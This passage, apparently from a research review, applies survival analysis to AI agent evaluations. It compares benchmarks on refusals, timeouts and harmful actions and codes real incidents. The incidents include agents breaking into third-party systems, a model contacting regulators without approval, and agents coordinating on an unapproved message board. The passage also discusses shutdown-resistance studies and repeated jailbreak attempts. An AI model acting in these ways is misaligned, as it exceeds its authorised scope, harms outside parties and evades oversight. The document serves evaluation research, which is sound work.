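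Shang and colleagues also removed opportunities for a person to review an action before it took effect. Of the cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 52.3% became unsafe. This could happen even if the models behaved no more recklessly, because the judges could reasonably call the same proposed action safe where a person would review it and unsafe where nobody would.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called FeasiGen to make tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run of a task has in common. For instance, a payment task might lose the only tool that can send a payment. People checked a sample of the 1,036 tasks produced this way and agreed that about 94% were impossible.

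Before starting, each agent had to judge whether it could complete the task and reply with a stop signal if not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%, the lowest and highest averages among nine models. The kind of task also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued in 29.4% of tasks from a set that tests calls to software functions, but in 99.1% from a set with longer customer service conversations.

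These rates describe only the decision before the first step. An agent that wrongly starts may recognize the problem three calls later and stop, or it may keep trying until its budget runs out. Wrongly continuing also does not count as harm here. The main consequence that Cheng and colleagues measure is wasted computation, and they do not score forbidden shortcuts. A model that always starts and then stops honestly would score badly on this test but could still have a harm hazard of zero.

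### Benchmarks that reward stopping

Other benchmarks cover later steps of the task. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 889 questions that have no proper answer because they contain a false premise, lack necessary details or ask for something nobody knows. Each agent could make up to eight searches. The best model declined for the right reason on only 42.9% of the questions. Nine of the ten models declined for the right reason less often with the search tool than without it.

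Unlike many evaluations, Xie and colleagues count running out of searches separately from giving a made-up answer. In their results, models with fewer made-up answers often had more runs that exhausted the search budget, and did not necessarily decline more often. Those runs are censored. GPT-5.4 rarely ran out of searches. It declined for the right reason on 25.2% of questions and invented an answer on 72.7%. An invented answer is a failure, but it is not a harmful action in the sense that tampering with a test or moving somebody's money is.

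*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and decline or ask a question in the other. The versions differ in a single detail, such as missing information or a conflict between two records. An agent that always acts or always declines gets half the tasks right but never both tasks in a pair. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

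The paper also describes agents that cause harm before they decline. In one case, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a new one. The agent cancels the flight, finds that it cannot make the new booking as requested, and reports the problem. In a competing risks analysis, this is harm, even though the final message alone would resemble safe quitting. Liu and colleagues catch such cases by checking the tool calls as well as the final reply.

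Their accuracy scores still cannot be used as harm rates. About half the pairs involve only requests for information, so the agent has no critical action to take. In the rest, an agent can fail by doing the damage or by stopping without a proper explanation, and the second kind of failure harms nobody. An analyst would need to count the two kinds separately and know the step at which the agent took each critical action. The logs of tool calls should contain that information.

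*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) studies when agents stop. According to Bouke, it classifies stopping as timely, delayed or failed in search, shopping and command-line tasks. He observes that benchmarks of this kind measure stopping well but don't measure harmful effects, as other benchmarks do. A delayed stop could be almost as good as a timely one if the agent only ran a few needless searches before stopping, but far worse if it deleted something.

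*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied what makes search agents stop when they have a budget of eight actions. Some agents received no guidance about stopping, while others received permission to stop, a reminder of the budget, an explicit rule or a stated cost for each search. The researchers also asked the agents to judge the evidence, and compared stopping decisions made at the same point in a run.

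Matching by time is important because an agent could stop more often late in a run only because its budget is nearly gone. In simulations, agents that followed a clock or a deadline showed no difference on the time-matched measure, while agents that responded to the evidence did. The real agents that had no guidance or only a budget reminder behaved much more like the simulated agents that followed a clock or a deadline. For every model in these two conditions, the 95% upper limit for the difference was below 0.06. A quitting hazard that rises during an episode therefore does not by itself show that the agent has recognized a hopeless task. To find that out, evaluators have to record what the agent had found by each step, as well as whether it stopped.

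## Time-to-event studies of language models

Several teams have recorded whether and when language models fail, and have fitted survival models to the results. Most of these studies concern mild failures, such as taking a small reward too early or getting a math problem wrong. An evaluator of harm and quitting would need the same methods and, as these studies do, would have to decide how to treat runs that end some other way.

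### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the episode, while an agent that never eats earns two. Time is measured in steps, the event is eating the marshmallow, and agents still waiting at the last step are censored.

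The researchers ran 84,540 episodes with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek 3.1. They varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before answering. The claim rate averaged 17.6% across the 512 combinations of model and condition. There were 14,025 claims in total, or 16.6% of episodes.

The Kaplan–Meier curve gives the share of agents still waiting after each step. It fell by about six percentage points at the first decision and slowly after that. Kaplan–Meier is sound here because claiming is the only way to end an episode early. Every other episode runs to the same last step, so one minus Kaplan–Meier is the share of agents that claimed.

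Adding up the share of agents still waiting at each step gives the mean number of steps waited, which was 16.47. Statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time, because it stops counting at the end of the test. The 82.4% of agents that never claimed waited 19 steps, so they account for about 15.7 of the 16.47. The agents that claimed account for the remaining 0.8, an average of under five steps each. The paper also gives a median of about 17 steps for the agents that claimed, but that can't be right, because if half of them had waited 17 steps or more, their mean would be at least 8.5.

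The hazard regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of claiming at a given step, among agents still waiting. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. Agents with no stated feelings about sweets had about a quarter the odds of agents that craved them. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents made no detectable difference.

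This regression gives each model its own level of risk but assumes the same pattern over time for all of them, whereas the researchers' own curves differ in shape. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's was high early and rose again near the end. A five-step test would therefore capture most of Gemini's risk but miss the late rise in Llama's. Letting the step effects vary by model can account for these differences.

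The same team examined Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more closely in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), which reports 19,200 episodes. These are probably the Gemini episodes from the larger study rather than an independent replication, since both papers count exactly 15 invalid ones. Gemini claimed in 24.1% of episodes, and about half of those claims came at the first decision. Isolating the agents multiplied the odds of claiming by 0.78, but this effect disappeared in the average over eight models.

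Isolation hardly changed how many Gemini agents held out to the end (76.3%, compared with 75.4% when agents could see one another). The odds ratio compares agents with the same persona, and the personas had very large effects (for Gemini, a child persona multiplied the odds by 66). Many agents were therefore probably almost certain to wait, or almost certain to claim, whatever the others did. A reader who saw only the odds ratio could easily overestimate the practical effect of isolation.

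If the agents could also leave with nothing, leaving would be a competing event, and Kaplan–Meier would no longer give the share of agents that claim. Suppose 40% of the agents still waiting after the first step left immediately, regardless of what they would have done later. The claim rate would fall from 17.6% to about 13%, but a Kaplan–Meier analysis that coded those exits as censored would still give 17.6%.

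Adding an exit might also change how readily agents claim while they stay. In the original task, an agent can stop waiting only by taking the marshmallow. The researchers used a language model to sort the agents' stated reasons for claiming, and 10.6% were fatigue or boredom, rising to 19.7% in the last six steps. They caution that these statements may not reflect what caused the choice. But some of these agents might have left without claiming if they could, and the test would then have recorded fewer claims at those steps.

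### Repeated pressure in conversation

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long chatbots keep giving a correct answer when a user repeatedly challenges it. They measured time in rounds of challenge, up to eight, and defined the event as the first wrong answer. They censored conversations in which the model was still correct after round eight. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns, and include only conversations that began with a correct answer.

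The team compared three kinds of survival model. Cox regression multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor for each characteristic, accelerated failure time models stretch or shrink the time until failure, and random survival forests average many decision trees. The accelerated failure time models predicted failures best. Cox regression fitted less well, partly because the effect of an abrupt change in the user's messages varied from round to round.

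Such abrupt changes raised the hazard sharply, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Conversations with more total change survived longer, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that models adapt. That interpretation is doubtful, because the accelerated failure time models use summaries of each conversation, and a conversation that fails at round two has had little time to accumulate change. Cox regression avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same round, and it also found a lower hazard with more total change. But a conversation that has already survived several abrupt changes may be one where the model was hard to sway from the start.

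The researchers also turned one model into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two rounds. Of 140 test conversations, 88 ended in a wrong answer. The monitor raised an alert before 76% of these failures, typically two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other 52 conversations. A simpler rule based only on changes in the messages caught 62% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 32%.

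The coding has no category for refusals. The conversations come from a benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), built from multiple-choice questions and fixed follow-up messages. A language model marks each answer as right or wrong. If a chatbot withdraws its answer and declines to give another, the evaluator has to code that reply as wrong, which would count it as a failure, or as right, which would keep it in the risk set. An evaluator of harm would want a third code, because a medical chatbot telling a patient to ask a doctor is very different from one insisting on the wrong dose.

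The script also continues after a wrong answer, so the model may return to the right one. The survival analysis ignores such recoveries because it stops at the first error. Stopping there is reasonable for irreversible harm, but less so for a mistake that the chatbot corrects in its next message.

Topol (2026) measured harmful output directly in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*. The study sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models, repeating each request word for word until the model complied, up to a limit of ten attempts. It measured time in attempts, treated the first compliant reply as the event, and censored requests that had not succeeded by the tenth attempt.

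| Model | Requests withstood after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest, and the difference between the other two models was not statistically significant. Topol codes refusals as non-events and keeps the request in the risk set, which is correct for a test in which the attacker always tries again. In an agent episode, however, declining to go on ends the run, so the result resembles the harm rate of an agent that somebody restarts after every quit, up to a limit. If attackers usually gave up after two refusals, or the provider suspended their accounts, those endings would be competing events and fewer requests would succeed.

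Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten attempts. The reason may simply be that some requests were easier than others, as with the mixed tasks that Zhao analyzed, though Topol describes the early peak as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. The study's description of single-turn attacks implies that each attempt starts a new conversation. If so, the model has no memory of earlier attempts, and its chance of complying with a given request stays the same. The pooled hazard would still fall because the easier requests tend to succeed early, leaving the harder ones. About 57% of requests withstood five attempts, so if all had been equally hard, about 32% (57% squared) would have withstood ten, compared with the actual 48%.

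The median times are also easy to misread. Topol reports a median of two attempts for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2, although Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the requests and Llama with 10%. Llama's median must exclude the requests it never complied with, since they were the majority.

Errors in judging replies matter more when a test stops at the first success. Topol used a language model as the judge, which disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of cases on a separate data set. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of refusals, 18% of requests that a model always refused would appear to succeed within ten attempts. The real error rate on Qwen's refusals must have been well below 2%, because only 7% of requests to it counted as successes. Evaluators of long agent episodes face the same problem if they judge every step.

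### Correct, incorrect and unfinished answers

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) comes closest to the analysis that harm and quitting require. Its method, CRATER, treats correct and incorrect answers as competing events. CRATER measures time in tokens and censors responses that reach the limit of 4,096 tokens. The data consist of 278,700 responses, ten from each of ten open-weight models to each of 2,787 competition math problems. About 3.4% of responses reached the limit.

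CRATER treats time as nearly continuous, since a response can contain thousands of tokens. Let $h_1(t)$ be the hazard of finishing with a correct answer, $h_2(t)$ the hazard of finishing with an incorrect one, and $S(t)$ the probability of still being unfinished at token t. The likelihood multiplies one term per response:

$$L=\prod_n h_1(T_n)^{c_n}\,h_2(T_n)^{w_n}\,S(T_n).$$

Here $T_n$ is the length of response n, $c_n$ is one if it was correct and zero otherwise, and $w_n$ is one if it was incorrect and zero otherwise. A finished response contributes the probability of lasting that long multiplied by the hazard of the ending it had. An unfinished response contributes only $S(4096)$, because nobody knows how it would have ended. Since $S$ depends on both hazards, a correct answer at token 900 is also evidence that the hazard of an incorrect answer was low up to that point.

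Each hazard depends on the problem's text, the language model and the number of tokens generated so far. Jiang and colleagues represent the text as ten numbers, which a program derives from the text's meaning using the known subjects and difficulty levels of other problems. Before a response begins, the fitted model predicts the probability that the response will be correct, incorrect or unfinished at any number of tokens up to the limit.

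Evaluators often report accuracy only for finished answers, and these data show how misleading that can be. The table gives results for four of the ten models on the 1,387 held-out problems.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 91.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
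| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

Qwen3.5-35B was the most accurate of the ten models among finished responses but fourth when every response was counted, while Gemma4-31B rose from fifth to first. Leaving out unfinished responses favors models that run out of tokens on problems they might have got wrong. The ranking of hypothetical models A and B reversed for the same reason when an evaluator counted harm only over finished episodes, but here the reversal occurs in measured data.

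Jiang and colleagues also used the data to test whether the hazards are constant. They fitted a second version of their model in which the hazards do not change with the number of tokens, and used both versions to predict how often at least one of ten responses would be correct within a given limit. They applied the same kind of statistical correction to both predictions.

| Limit | Actual | CRATER | Constant hazards |
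|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.4% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 83.8% | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 95.8% | 93.9% | 95.2% |

Constant hazards imply that some responses finish almost immediately, but the shortest response in the data has 74 tokens. The constant-hazard version did slightly better than CRATER at the full limit but poorly at shorter limits. An agent evaluator who assumes constant hazards could likewise match the harm rate at the tested budget but get it wrong at a shorter one.

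### Choosing a model before it answers

The researchers used CRATER to choose a model and a token limit for each problem in advance. The method predicts the probability of a correct answer and the expected number of tokens for every combination, and favors combinations with a high chance of success relative to their cost. The expected number of tokens is the area under $S(t)$, just as the mean number of steps waited is. The best version lowered the mean cost by 53.39% compared with sending every problem to Gemma4-31B, with 96.42% of answers correct instead of 97.30%.

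Much of that saving does not depend on competing risks. A simpler method that looked up results for the most similar problems saved 43.95% at almost the same accuracy, and even a fixed mixture of models, the same for every problem, saved 20.38%. CRATER is therefore better compared with the lookup method, and it cost 17% less than that method.

The prices were also hypothetical and based mainly on model size. When all models had the same base price, CRATER's saving shrank to between 5.55% and 11.73%, and accuracy fell by more than the study's limit of one percentage point. Most of the chosen combinations kept the full 4,096 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about the value of choosing a shorter budget.

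### Adapting CRATER to harm and quitting

The same likelihood works for agent episodes, with steps in place of tokens. Each finished episode contributes the probability of ending as it did at the step where it ended, such as $e_tR(t-1)$ for harm at step $t$. Each unfinished episode contributes $R(K)$. An evaluator can maximize the product of these terms by fitting a multinomial logit with standard software.

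Studies of harmful action and safe quitting would need more careful event definitions than CRATER. In CRATER, a program checks only the final answer, but evaluators of harm would have to check every action. They would also have to separate quitting from failure. CRATER would presumably count a response as incorrect if it explained why a math problem could not be solved, but an agent given an impossible task may be right to respond that way.

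Harmful actions may also be too rare to fit a model as flexible as CRATER, which uses 20 parameters to describe how each hazard changes over time for each language model, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary changes. Even Gemma4-31B, the most accurate language model, gave 330 incorrect answers in 13,870 test responses. If an agent did harm in one episode in a thousand, 13,870 episodes would contain about 14 harmful actions, enough to estimate a rough average but not a detailed curve. The evaluator would need a simpler statistical model or many more episodes.

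CRATER also assumes that a given feature of a problem changes the hazard by the same factor for every model. That may be too strict for harmful actions, since a scenario that makes one agent more likely to cause harm may not affect another. The analyst could let these effects differ between models, but this would require still more parameters. Features measured during the episode, such as whether the agent has found a contradiction in the tests, could also help, but a prediction made before the first step could not use them.

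Jiang and colleagues estimated results at shorter limits by cutting off recorded responses at those limits. This method would fail for agents that know their budget and adjust their behavior to it.

An operator could use the adapted model to choose an agent and a budget for each task, maximizing completion while keeping predicted harm below a limit. The routing results suggest aiming somewhat below that limit. Jiang and colleagues allowed at most about 1.3% of responses to remain unfinished, and every routing method met the corresponding limit on the problems used to tune it. On new problems, three of the four methods that took the problem into account exceeded it, leaving about 1.5% unfinished. A similar excess of harmful actions could matter much more than a few extra unfinished math answers.

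These studies show that researchers can estimate hazards for language models from tens or hundreds of thousands of runs, but none models harmful action and safe quitting as competing events. The only way to exit the marshmallow task is to claim, the chatbot studies do not treat refusal as an ending, and CRATER's competing events are correct and incorrect answers to math problems.

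## What published evaluations and incident reports record

If published evaluations included the right logs, an analyst could estimate the hazards of harm and quitting without running new episodes. Bouke looked for such logs in 102 evaluations of AI agents, and for similar information in 22 incident reports, all dated between January 1, 2025 and September 26, 2026. None of the evaluations had released everything his estimator needs.

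### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of developers and safety institutes, and followed citations in both directions. He included only evaluations in which an agent acted over more than one step and the researchers measured at least one relevant behavior, such as unauthorized action, stopping on an impossible task or running out of budget. He stopped searching when two rounds of queries in a row produced no new evaluations that met these criteria.

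He then asked the same questions about each evaluation: what its unit of length was, what the budget was and whether the agent knew it, which endings had their own codes, how it treated blocked attempts and exhausted budgets, and whether its logs were released. A script turned the answers into verdicts on which hazards an outsider could estimate, so he could not adjust the verdicts by hand.

| What the evaluation records or releases | Evaluations, out of 102 |
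|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a rule violation | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these, each as an outcome in its own right | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Exhausted budgets separately from failures, at least in part | 20 |
| Whether the agent knows its budget, at least in part | 10 |
| Logs of each step, at least in part | 26 |

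The 87 in the first row include both effects outside the agent's permitted scope and shortcuts such as cheating on a test, which Bouke did not count separately. Another 79 evaluations merged budget exhaustion with failure, but that figure includes papers that don't mention the distinction. Some of their authors may have logs that would separate budget exhaustion from failure.

According to the script's results, an analyst could recover the harm hazard from 11 of the 26 evaluations with step-by-step logs, and the quitting hazard from three. Both hazards are recoverable from only one, a 2025 Palisade study of agents that resist being shut down, and its logs only partly separate exhausted budgets from failures. Bouke could not confirm public step-by-step logs for at least 17 of the 20 evaluations that record both outcomes. Xu and Wu's study of office tasks came closest to meeting all his conditions.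 It separates exhausted budgets and records blocked attempts, but has no code for stopping.

### How reliable the counts are

In Bouke's single-author paper, one person did the first coding. A second coder, who could not see the first coder's answers, answered the main questions again for all 22 incidents and a random sample of 30 evaluations. The two coders agreed on whether a study records harm or rule-breaking for 90% of the sampled evaluations, and on whether it records safe stopping in any form for 87%. They agreed less often, for 73% to 77%, on whether a study separates blocked attempts, separates exhausted budgets or releases its logs, and for only half on the unit it uses.

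Percent agreement overstates reliability when most of the answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is zero when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance. For the 90% figure, kappa is 0.62, because two coders answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 74% of the time. For the questions with 73% to 77% agreement, kappa is between 0.31 and 0.47.

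Bouke then tightened the definitions and recoded 50 evaluations from the original papers, including every one that seemed to release step-by-step logs. This changed 108 of the first coder's 550 answers, or about one in five. The other 52 evaluations still have their original answers, some of which would probably change if they were recoded too. If every unclear answer were counted in the evaluations' favor, the number that treat safe stopping as a separate outcome would rise from 26 to 38, and the number that do so for both outcomes would rise from 20 to 27. Still, none would meet every condition.

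That last result depends partly on how much data the audit requires. Bouke based the audit's questions on his own model, which requires a separate record of blocked attempts, and he acknowledges that the questions favor the data his model requires. An analyst who wants only the harm and quitting hazards at the tested budget could do without that record. Dropping the requirement would hardly help, though, because only the Palisade study has usable logs of both harm and quitting.

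Some of Bouke's interpretations of individual studies are also doubtful. He treats Cheng and colleagues' rates of wrongly starting an impossible task as the share of runs in which the agent had not quit by the turn limit, although those rates cover only the first decision. He also treats Yu and colleagues' rates of attempted and completed violations as measurements from the same runs, although they come from separate versions of the test. Neither problem affects the counts in the table.

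### What evaluators do with unanswered runs

Benchmarks published since summer 2026 vary in how they treat refusals and timeouts. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models ordinary business requests in a simulated company. Each of the 41 tasks contained something that could lead to a violation, such as a confidential score next to the information a customer had asked for. Every model attempted every task three times, for 123 runs per model.

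In 33 of the 2,337 runs, the agent gave no usable answer. It might have refused to start, used the wrong format, hit a provider error, or exceeded the conversation length the model could handle. Sadon and colleagues exclude these runs from the violation rate and report their number beside it. They say this favors a model that refuses to start a hard task, and that readers can use the counts to correct for it.

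The table does so for the four models with the lowest rates.

| Model | Violations | Unanswered runs | Unanswered runs left out | Counted as harmless | Counted as violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 3 | 21.7% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Nova Pro | 28 | 1 | 23.0% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 0 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

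Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest violation rate of the four models if its three unanswered runs are left out or counted as harmless, and ties for the highest if they are counted as violations. The differences are far too small to rank the models, and Sadon and colleagues put all four in one tier.

In all three runs, Opus 5.5 refused to start the same task, in which a user presses the agent to delete records that company policy says it must keep. A correct agent refuses to delete them, so declining at the start is arguably safe quitting at step 1. The three runs then count as harmless in the denominator for the cumulative incidence of violations, which gives 21.1%. Leaving them out gives 21.7%, which makes Opus 5.5 look slightly worse. Leaving them out makes the model look better only if the comparison is with what it would have done had it started, and if it would have broken the rules in more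 than 21.7% of those runs. Counting all three as violations is a pessimistic guess, because the 18 other models attempted the task 54 times and the whole benchmark has only 13 runs classed as actions against policy, almost all of them attempts at this deletion.

Nova Pro completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly. Another 64 contained no violation but did not achieve the goal. That category includes both declined tasks and wrong answers, so the published totals don't show whether Nova Pro was cautious or unable to do the task. The benchmark's software stores every tool call and the reason each run ended, so the researchers could probably separate the two.

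Excluding refusals can also distort scores for ability. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can analyze genetic data from disease monitoring. It excludes refusals from the pass rate and counts timeouts as incorrect, on the grounds that an expert would finish well within the six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its best set-up, tied for first place at 50.2%. But Anthropic's models refused 18% to 31% of tasks, depending on the set-up, while OpenAI's refused 8% to 9% in the set-up in which GPT-5.5 tied for first. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 46% of all tasks correctly, and Opus 4.8 between 35% and 41%. Bhasin and colleagues warn that a model could raise its score by declining the tasks it is most likely to fail, though they saw no sign that any of these models did.

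Counting every refusal as a failure has the opposite problem. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate*, when they tested agents three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. The last column below shows their results for three versions of GPT-5.6, recalculated without the refusals.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Solved, of all 117 runs | Solved, of runs not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
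| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |

The models' order reverses completely when refused runs are excluded. Sol solved every challenge it did not refuse, but there were only 11 such runs, and they may have been easy ones. Its 9.4% score across all runs counts refusals as failures, so it measures what a user gets from the product. An evaluator who read that score as a measure of hacking skill would badly underestimate the model. Kassianik and colleagues make the same point about Claude Fable 5, which scored zero because it refused all 117 runs.

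*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports the runs the provider blocked, the runs the model refused and the runs that went ahead as shares of the same total, so readers can calculate other rates. On legitimate biology tasks, for example, the provider's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in 40% of runs, and the model refused in another 4%. The model can refuse only what the filter lets through, so it refused about 7% of the runs that reached it. A stricter filter would lower the 4% without making the model more willing to help.

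About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced nothing to grade, and Wintermute and colleagues count them as not blocked. This is the weak point in the scheme, because if some of those runs were refusals, the published refusal rates are too low.

### Timeouts and blocked actions

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and separate passes, wrong answers and timeouts. Timeouts made up more than half of the failed runs, but their share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the software that connected the model to its tools.

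The researchers then gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one software package than with another, but most of that gap disappeared with the extra time. With the slower package, the agent had mostly been running out of time rather than failing at the tasks.

Terminal-Bench also grades an agent's work when its time runs out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. A run that reaches its time limit may likewise already contain a harmful action, so evaluators need to check the log before coding the run as censored. The analysis excludes runs that failed because of the test infrastructure, about 27% of the total. Excluding so many runs could bias the results unless the failures were unrelated to what the agents were doing.

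Evaluators also disagree about whether a blocked action counts as harm. Sadon and colleagues block every attempt to change the company's data but grade the attempt as if it had succeeded. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, count unauthorized messages and spending only if they go through. They work for Wajo, which makes the personal assistant Fo, and tested Fo with and without its guardrails. In runs designed to elicit violations, Fo committed them in 10 of 172 runs with the guardrails on and 20 of 173 with them off.

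In the logs, Fo tried to send much the same unwanted emails in both versions. The guardrails held the messages back and made Fo ask the user first. In Bouke's terms, fewer attempts succeeded, while the chance of an attempt changed little. Under the rule Sadon and colleagues use, the two versions might have looked nearly the same on those tasks.

Olieslagers and colleagues also divide unfinished runs into more categories than most evaluators do. These include stopping early, giving up on a task that can be done, asking the user needlessly and handing the task to a person. They use the categories in tests of whether Fo completes ordinary errands, where quitting is usually a fault. The categories would be at least as useful in runs designed to elicit harmful actions.

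### How to code the incidents

The 22 incidents in the audit are mostly cases from 2026 in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Twelve happened during evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training and one in ordinary use. According to Bouke, the agent kept going in 13 of the incidents, and five reports don't mention stopping. In the table, several of the best-documented cases are coded by the rule that the first harmful action ends the episode.

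| Case | What the agent did | Code | What else to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abort, could not, and later broke into outside systems | Harm | Each failed attempt to stop |
| Gemini, three runs | Stopped on recognizing that its target was real | Harm, if it had already entered the system | The later stop and its cause |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into a real system, then stopped | Harm | The later stop |
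| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Recognized that the target was real and continued | Harm in all four | That the runs share a scenario |
| Claude 4 model in a designed test | Contacted regulators and the media without approval | Harm | Whom it was allowed to contact |
| OpenAI agents | Used an unapproved message board | Harm at the first forbidden message | Whether the task was possible, and which agents shared the board |

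In the Opus 4.6 run, a broken command kept the model from quitting. Anthropic found the run in August 2026, in transcripts from January, and reports that the model broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. The run therefore stays in the risk set until the first break-in.

Bouke interprets the Gemini runs as cases where the agent stopped safely because it discovered that the target was real. But he also calls the runs intrusions, and his table lists them as having an effect outside the permitted scope. If entering the real system is the harmful action, each stop came too late to count as safe quitting. If the harmful action is a later step, such as taking data, the agent may have stopped before it. An evaluator has to define the harmful action before looking at the runs, because otherwise it is tempting to give credit to an agent that behaved well in the end.

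*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how an Anthropic research model compromised a company's application, then stopped its attack after determining that the host was unrelated to its exercise. Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models involved had stopped by itself. It thought this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

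For a second report in September, Anthropic restarted the research model from points in the original transcript and let it continue. The model went on attacking in most of these runs, so the original stop may have been luck. Restarting an agent many times from the same point is a direct way to estimate its chance of stopping there, which a single run cannot provide. These runs concern stopping after harm, which is not the quitting hazard, but evaluators could use the same method at a step before any harm has occurred.

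In the designed test, a Claude 4 model escalated to outsiders its operator had not approved. Bouke codes that as an effect outside the agent's scope, so contacting a person does not always count as safe quitting.

### OpenAI's impossible tasks

In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation set up an improvised message board, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI named impossible tasks as one of the causes. According to its report, as quoted by Bouke, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

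If the agents discussed D tasks in all, the discussed share of the never-solved tasks was 0.93D/198, and the discussed share of the other 700 was 0.07D/700. D cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. The agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, because that total would already include all 198 never-solved tasks. They therefore discussed at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

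The ratio compares tasks, so it is not a ratio of hazards. An agent that cannot complete its task keeps running and has more steps in which to post a message. If agents spent ten times as many steps on the never-solved tasks, the extra time could produce a ratio of about ten, even if their chance of posting at each step stayed the same. A higher hazard would have to explain the rest. The published figures contain no step counts, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 47 comes from extra steps and how much from a higher hazard. OpenAI's remark that the models rarely gave up suggests a quitting hazard near zero, but it is not a measured rate.

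The 1,200 agents also shared information, so an analyst computing a confidence interval should treat them as closer to one large cluster than to 1,200 independent episodes.

### Why incidents cannot give rates

Nearly every case in the table ends in harm because developers report a run when something has gone wrong. If an agent meets the same situation and quits before doing anything forbidden, there is usually no incident to report. Of the 22 incidents, 20 had an effect outside the permitted scope, and the other two were designed experiments. The 13 cases in which agents kept going are therefore very weak evidence of how often agents keep going.

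The reports also leave out most blocked attempts because, as Bouke observes, a report written after an effect records the attempt that succeeded. Reports appear late, too. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, but OpenAI didn't detect this until August 11 and disclosed it on September 24. A search that ended on September 26 must have missed other incidents from that summer, so a falling count in the latest months would not mean that agents had become safer.

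Even a developer with all its own transcripts has trouble choosing the denominator for a rate of harmful runs. In its July review, Anthropic found six runs with unauthorized access among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. After finding the Opus 4.6 run, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Adding the Opus 4.6 run to the original six gives seven, or about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same harmful runs. In many of the additional transcripts, the agent may never have been in a position to do this kind of harm.

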